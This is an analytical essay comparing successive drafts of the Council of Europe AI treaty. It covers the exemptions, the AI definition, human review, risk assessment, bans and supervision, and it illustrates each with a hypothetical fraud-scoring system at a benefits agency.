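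The National Law Review article also lists law enforcement among the exemptions the Commission sought, but the final text contains no such exemption. The Commission's influence does not easily explain the defence exclusion either, since it was already in the chair's draft of January 2023, before serious negotiation began. The demand to exempt national security came more from EU governments than from the Commission. Müller and Vieth-Ditlmann, in *Europe's Approach to AI regulation*, likewise blamed "governments' security advocates" for the gap in both the treaty and the AI Act.

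### Research and tests on real people

The revised zero draft had no research exemption. The chair added one in July 2023. Article 4(2) exempted research and development unless researchers tested or used a system in ways that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Suppose a benefits agency is developing software to score claims for likely fraud. The treaty does not apply while its engineers work with invented data, but it does apply if they run a trial that delays payments to real claimants with high scores.

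In December, each of the three scope options on private companies had its own research clause. Option A kept the July rule. Option B included wording that would have covered research whenever designing or developing a system could itself interfere with rights, which would have left little of the exemption. An alternative proposal put research fully in scope. Under Option C, the treaty would not have prevented any research that complied with domestic law, so protection for the claimants in the trial would have depended heavily on that law.

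Article 3(3) of the final text returns to the July rule and narrows the exemption to systems "not yet made available for use". Once the agency has put its software into service, further research on it is no longer exempt. Even before release, the treaty covers a trial on real claimants if it has "the potential to interfere" with their rights. It is less clear whether the treaty covers a trial in which the software scores real claimants but no official sees the results. No claimant loses money in such a trial, but the agency is still processing personal data, and the word "potential" is a reason to apply the treaty.

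Babická and Giacomin object that the exemption allows developers to build systems that violate human rights from the start. The explanatory report partly addresses this objection by stating that once a system becomes available, its design and development must in principle comply too. But by then the agency has already paid for the software and has a reason to defend it.

According to Hoxtell, the dispute over research was minor compared with those over companies and security. Civil society groups wanted obligations from the design stage onwards, while officials feared that detailed rules would stifle innovation and argued that harm arises when people use a system. Digital Watch reported during the talks that the draft excluded research, but did not mention the testing condition that appears in the July and final texts.

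### Three definitions of an AI system

The revised zero draft defined an AI system as one that used statistical or other mathematical methods to perform functions "commonly associated with" human intelligence and that assisted or replaced human judgment. The definition also referred to each Party's domestic law, so the treaty's coverage could have varied between countries.

The July draft dropped the reference to human intelligence from the definition. Any algorithmic system that used such methods would count as AI if it generated content or if it assisted or replaced human decision-making. This definition was broad enough to include quite simple software, and the Conference of the Parties could reinterpret it as technology developed.

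By December, negotiators had replaced this with wording drawn from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which had revised its own definition on 8 November 2023. An AI system now "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions. The explanatory report contrasts this with simpler software that only follows rules written by people. On a natural reading, the three definitions would treat common kinds of software as follows:

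| Software | January 2023 | July 2023 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every benefit claim above a fixed income limit | Unclear | Probably AI | Not AI |
| Learns from past claims to predict fraud | AI | AI | AI |
| Generates pictures for entertainment | Unclear | AI | AI |

The final definition leaves out some software that applies fixed rules, even though such software can affect people's rights, for example by depriving someone of benefits, just as predictive software can. But the definition gives governments a term they can use consistently across different sets of rules. Hoxtell found that business representatives had asked for a definition in line with the OECD's, and the law firm Burges Salmon remarked that the treaty now matched the AI Act as well. Parties may make the definition more specific in their own law, but the explanatory report says they may not narrow it.

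The description of what the treaty regulates also changed. The revised zero draft mainly used the phrase "design, development and application", although it also defined a system's "lifecycle" and applied the treaty throughout it. The July draft listed "design, development, use and decommissioning". From December, most of the main articles referred to "activities within the lifecycle of artificial intelligence systems", without defining the term. The explanatory report gives examples missing from the earlier lists, including data collection, supply and monitoring.

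The new phrase makes it easier to argue that the treaty covers a company acting on the state's behalf, even if it only supplies fraud-scoring software to a benefits agency. But Article 3(2) uses the same phrase, so the security exemption can also cover every stage from the first data collection to the system's retirement.

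## Individual rights, risk assessment and supervision

The drafts differed on what a person harmed by an AI system covered by the treaty could demand, and on who would check that the state had complied. Negotiators restored some protections that the chair had removed and added others late, so protections did not simply shrink from one draft to the next.

| Subject | January 2023 | July 2023 | December 2023 | Final text |
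|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of AI-informed decisions | A right | General procedural guarantees | General guarantees; importance of human review mentioned | General guarantees |
| Knowing that one is dealing with a machine | A right | A right, unless obvious | Duty to notify; "seek to" in brackets | Duty to "seek to ensure" notification |
| Risk management | State gives guidance and makes developers and users act | State takes measures, including testing and publication | Almost the same text, all in brackets | State takes measures; testing kept, publication dropped |
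| Bans on certain uses | State must make them possible | State must set up mechanisms | Same, in brackets | State must assess the need |
| Human dignity | Own article | Purpose clause | Own article | Own article |
| Health and environment | Own article | Environment listed among risks | Own article, environment in brackets | Preamble only |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | – | – | Paragraph in brackets | Part of the transparency article |
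| Whistleblowers | – | – | Article in brackets | – |
| National supervision | Independent authorities for the risk rules | Independent mechanisms for the whole treaty | As in July | As in July |
| Reports by Parties | – | – | – | Required |
| Disputes between Parties | Arbitration or the International Court of Justice possible by agreement | Same, in brackets | No mention of either, in brackets | No mention of either |
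| Federal clause | – | – | Heading only | Included |

### A benefit refused on an AI system's advice

Suppose a public agency refuses a woman's claim for unemployment benefit. An official signs the refusal, but he is following the advice of an AI system.

The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) used the term "artificial intelligence subject" for any person or organisation whose human rights, or connected legal rights, an AI system affected. Article 19 required the state to have the system's use recorded and, where appropriate, to tell the subject about that use in enough detail to challenge a decision made using the system.

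Article 20 added a right to human review whenever an AI system took, or "substantially" informed, a decision affecting human rights. This right would have applied even if an official signed the decision, because the article covered advice as well as automatic decisions. A person refused benefits would still have had to show that the refusal affected her human rights and not just an entitlement under benefits law. States could restrict the rights in both articles only by law and where necessary and proportionate in a democratic society.

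In the Council of Europe's July 2023 draft, the chair replaced human review with "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" in accordance with existing law. A claimant could still appeal to a tribunal if national law allowed it, but if national law gave her no way to have a person reconsider an AI system's advice, the treaty would not have created one. The chair also dropped the term "artificial intelligence subject" and the test for restricting remedies. Dropping the test removed states' express permission to restrict remedies, along with the standard that any restriction would have had to meet.

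The July draft kept the right to know that one is interacting with a machine and, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a person instead. This right would have helped the claimant if a chatbot had taken her application. To learn that software had advised the official, she would have had to rely on the separate duty to record and communicate the system's use.

By December, the Council of Europe's draft no longer included the option of dealing with a person. It mentioned human review again, but only in an introductory phrase about its importance, and it still required only procedural guarantees. The final text omits the phrase about human review.

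Article 14 of the final text requires a state to provide remedies only "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations". The claimant must have an effective way to complain to the competent authorities. This provision was still in brackets in December. The state must also ensure that the information about the system is sufficient for her to contest the refusal of her claim, but she receives it only "where appropriate and applicable". She cannot use the treaty to demand that a person reconsider her claim.

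Article 8's requirement for "oversight" of AI systems may not fill this gap. Amoroso argues in *Is there a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention* that the word refers to institutional supervision, such as audits and review boards, and not to a person who checks or overrules individual decisions. One of Hoxtell's interviewees suggested that a judge could still use the treaty to stop AI from overriding human decisions in ways that undermine fundamental rights. The article on human dignity and individual autonomy gives this reading some support, but the judge would have to derive the protection from a broad principle, whereas the revised zero draft stated it explicitly.

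### Rights or principles

On 4 July 2023, three days before the date of the July draft, eleven organisations objected to the direction of the talks. They sent their statement, *Negotiations of Council of Europe [Framework] Convention on AI* (2023), to CAI's chair and secretariat, according to ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023). The signatories included Access Now, Fair Trials and the European consumer organisation BEUC. They wanted the treaty to present established rights as rights rather than as "principles", which they feared governments would treat as mere guidelines. They also opposed making obligations depend on domestic law, since a treaty is meant to establish a common position.

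The wording of Article 1 supports their concern. In the January 2023 draft, the convention was to establish "principles, rules and rights". The July draft referred to "principles and obligations", and the final text refers only to "provisions".

However, the revised zero draft had already called equality and privacy "principles", and one of the eleven signatories, Global Partners Digital, had accepted this in April. It wrote in *First thoughts on the revised zero draft* (2023) that these articles reaffirmed human rights obligations despite the label.

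One argument for flexible wording is that the treaty, as Hoxtell notes, creates no new rights but applies existing ones to AI. General principles can also attract more states and outlast particular technologies. Article 21 of the final text prevents anyone from reading the treaty as a limit on existing human rights.

This is a good answer for privacy and equality, because a claimant can still rely on the original right, but a poor one for human review. The European Convention on Human Rights has no express right to have a person review an AI-informed decision, so the choice of wording decided whether the new treaty would add that protection or leave the matter to other laws.

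### Risk assessment

The revised zero draft required states to make developers and users reduce risks and keep records, and to give them "effective guidance" on assessing risks.

The chair's July proposal was stronger. Article 15 required each state to take its own measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks. Where appropriate, these had to include testing a system before its first use and publishing information about efforts to deal with its risks. The benefits agency might therefore have had to test its software before using it on real claims and tell the public how it had handled the risks. States also had to consider how long any harm would last and whether it was reversible.

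Governments had not agreed to this. *Council of Europe Committee on AI completes a first reading*, a note from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists the approach to identifying and mitigating risks among the main questions still open after that reading. In December, the whole article was in brackets, almost word for word as the chair had written it. It kept the older phrase "design, development, use and decommissioning", so negotiators had probably not yet reworked it.

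Article 16 of the final text is shorter. States must still require testing, where appropriate, before a system's first use, and now also when it is significantly modified. The article keeps monitoring and documentation but drops the duty to publish and the references to the environment and to the duration and reversibility of harm. States must "consider, where appropriate" the views of people whose rights are at stake, whereas the July draft required them to "integrate" those views.

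A late change strengthened the article's requirements. In the Council of Europe's version of 15 March 2024, risk measures "should" meet the listed requirements. The text that ministers adopted in May omits "should", so the opening "shall" now applies to the list. The change may have been meant only to tidy the legal wording, but it makes it harder for a government to treat testing or monitoring as optional.

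### Whether NGOs won Article 16

Hoxtell describes the duty in Article 16 to assess impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law as a success for civil society, based on an interview with a civil society representative. A government participant told Hoxtell that NGOs' arguments had influenced the treaty's language, but did not single out Article 16.

The drafts suggest that NGOs played a smaller role. Impact assessment was already in the revised zero draft, and Global Partners Digital wrote at the time that many of that draft's elements came from the final report of the expert committee that preceded CAI. The July draft turned guidance into a direct duty, but it came only three days after the civil society statement, so the statement is unlikely to have caused the change. NGOs may have influenced the chair earlier, through their comments and the plenaries.

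The signatories wanted states to make assessments mandatory and public for all AI systems used by public bodies and for other high-risk systems, and to list the results in a register. The final text requires neither publication nor a register. NGOs may well have helped to keep an article that was entirely in brackets in December, but saying that they secured it would overstate their role.

### From a power to ban to a duty to consider one

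The preceding committee's report had proposed a category of "unacceptable risk". According to Global Partners Digital, the report's examples included AI that infers emotions from biometric data, especially if this leads to mass surveillance, and social scoring that determines access to essential services. No later draft of the treaty named a prohibited use.

The revised zero draft of January required states to make it legally possible to impose a moratorium or ban where a national authority thought one "appropriate and necessary". The July draft went slightly further by requiring them to set up mechanisms for a ban "or other appropriate measures" against uses incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. In a statement that month, the NGOs asked for little more than the January wording and clear criteria for prohibitions.

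Article 16(4) of the final text requires a state only to "assess the need" for a ban or other measures where it considers a use incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that concludes that scoring benefit claimants on their social behaviour violates their rights is not obliged by Article 16(4) to ban the practice, or even to have a law that would allow a ban. It could not let the practice continue unchanged, because Article 4 requires measures to keep AI consistent with human rights obligations, but it could choose a milder remedy. Hoxtell's summary of the treaty, in which authorities should be able to impose bans, fits the 2023 drafts better than the adopted text.

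### Articles that came and went

In July 2023 the chair removed the separate articles on human dignity and on health and the environment, and the December draft restored both. The final text kept dignity as Article 7 but moved health and the environment to the preamble, which encourages states to consider wider risks, including those to employment. A preamble can guide interpretation but creates no duty of its own. Global Partners Digital (2024) listed the lack of separate provisions on labour, health and the environment among the treaty's shortcomings. Hoxtell counts the explanatory report's language on environmental impact assessments as another civil society success, but that report is not binding either.

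A provision on whistleblower protection appeared only in December, in brackets. It would have required states to protect, for example, an agency employee who revealed that the agency's software was wrongly rejecting claims. Negotiators had dropped it by March.

The December draft had a bracketed paragraph on detecting AI-generated content, a subject missing from the January and July drafts. The final text keeps the subject in Article 8, which includes the identification of such content among the transparency requirements.

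In July, the chair deleted "legal liability" from the article on accountability. The July text covered only violations of human rights, but the final version covers "adverse impacts" on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

### Euractiv's report on the January 2024 text

The details of Euractiv's report on the unpublished January 2024 text come from *Softening Stance*, a rewrite of its article on another website, and from a shorter summary by Digital Watch, so the exact wording may not be Euractiv's. Its main points compare with the published texts as follows:

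| Reported about the January text | December 2023 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| States need only "seek to ensure" protection of democratic processes | Already had "seek to ensure" and "seek to protect" | Keeps both phrases |
| The same wording weakens procedural guarantees | Firm duty on guarantees; "seek to" in brackets for notification | Firm duty on guarantees; "seek to ensure" for notification |
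| No protection of health and the environment | Own article | Preamble only |
| No measures to promote trust in AI | Article in brackets | Article 12 promotes reliability and trust in outputs |
| No requirement of human oversight of decisions | Introductory phrase only | None |
| No duty to publish risk information | Duty in brackets | None |

Euractiv's article is most useful on the provisions on health, the environment and publication. Negotiators removed these between December and March, and the article dates the removal to January. Other changes it describes happened earlier than it implies. The softer wording on democracy was already in the December draft, and negotiators had removed the right to human review and added the exemption for research in July.

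The point about trust conflicts with the final text. Either negotiators restored the provision in the last round, or the account describes a rewritten article as a deleted one. The claim that "seek to ensure" implies no binding obligation is also overstated. Under Article 5, a state "shall adopt or maintain" measures, so it must act even though it isn't required to achieve the result.

*Softening Stance* blames the dilution on the European Commission's insistence on matching the AI Act, even where the treaty could have gone further. That insistence does not easily explain the loss of human review, since the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Anonymous participants also accused the chair and the secretariat of siding with the United States and other observers. The drafts do not settle that charge, because the chair proposed the July wording that removed human review but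 also the strongest version of the article on risk.

### Supervision and the final clauses

National supervision became broader during the talks. The revised zero draft required independent "national supervisory authorities", mainly to oversee risk assessments. From July, the text required each state to have one or more independent "mechanisms" covering all the treaty's obligations, with the necessary powers, expertise and resources. A government can give this job to an existing body, such as an ombudsman.

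In April 2023, Global Partners Digital complained that the draft did not provide for cooperation with national human rights institutions. The July draft provided for it, and the final text still does, where practicable. The timing makes NGO influence more plausible here than for Article 16, although the drafts don't show who proposed the change.

International supervision is much weaker. The July 2023 statement called for independent oversight and enforcement by the Council of Europe as well as by national bodies, but no draft from 2023 or 2024 created an international body for this. Governments will review one another's progress at the Conference of the Parties, using the reports that Article 24 requires. None of the 2023 drafts included this reporting duty. The Conference will decide the format of the reports under rules that it must adopt by consensus, so a single government could block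 demanding rules. One of Hoxtell's interviewees expected the first states that ratify to set the precedent for how much others disclose.

The revised zero draft's clause on disputes mentioned binding arbitration and the International Court of Justice, but only "as agreed upon by the Parties concerned", so no state could have forced another into court. The final text mentions neither, but parties can still choose either one because Article 29 allows "any other peaceful means of their choice".

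The federal clause could matter more to individuals. The revised zero draft prohibited all reservations. Global Partners Digital welcomed this, but said that if reservations proved necessary, the treaty should allow them only for a few clearly identified provisions. The December draft had a heading for a federal clause but no text beneath it. Under Articles 33 and 34 of the final text, a federal state may reserve the right to accept obligations only as far as its division of powers allows. The treaty must still apply to its central government, which has to inform the states or provinces of the provisions that fall within their powers and encourage them to act.

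US states run unemployment insurance. If the United States ratified the treaty with this reservation, a claimant denied benefits by a state agency might have the treaty's protection only if that state chose to provide it.
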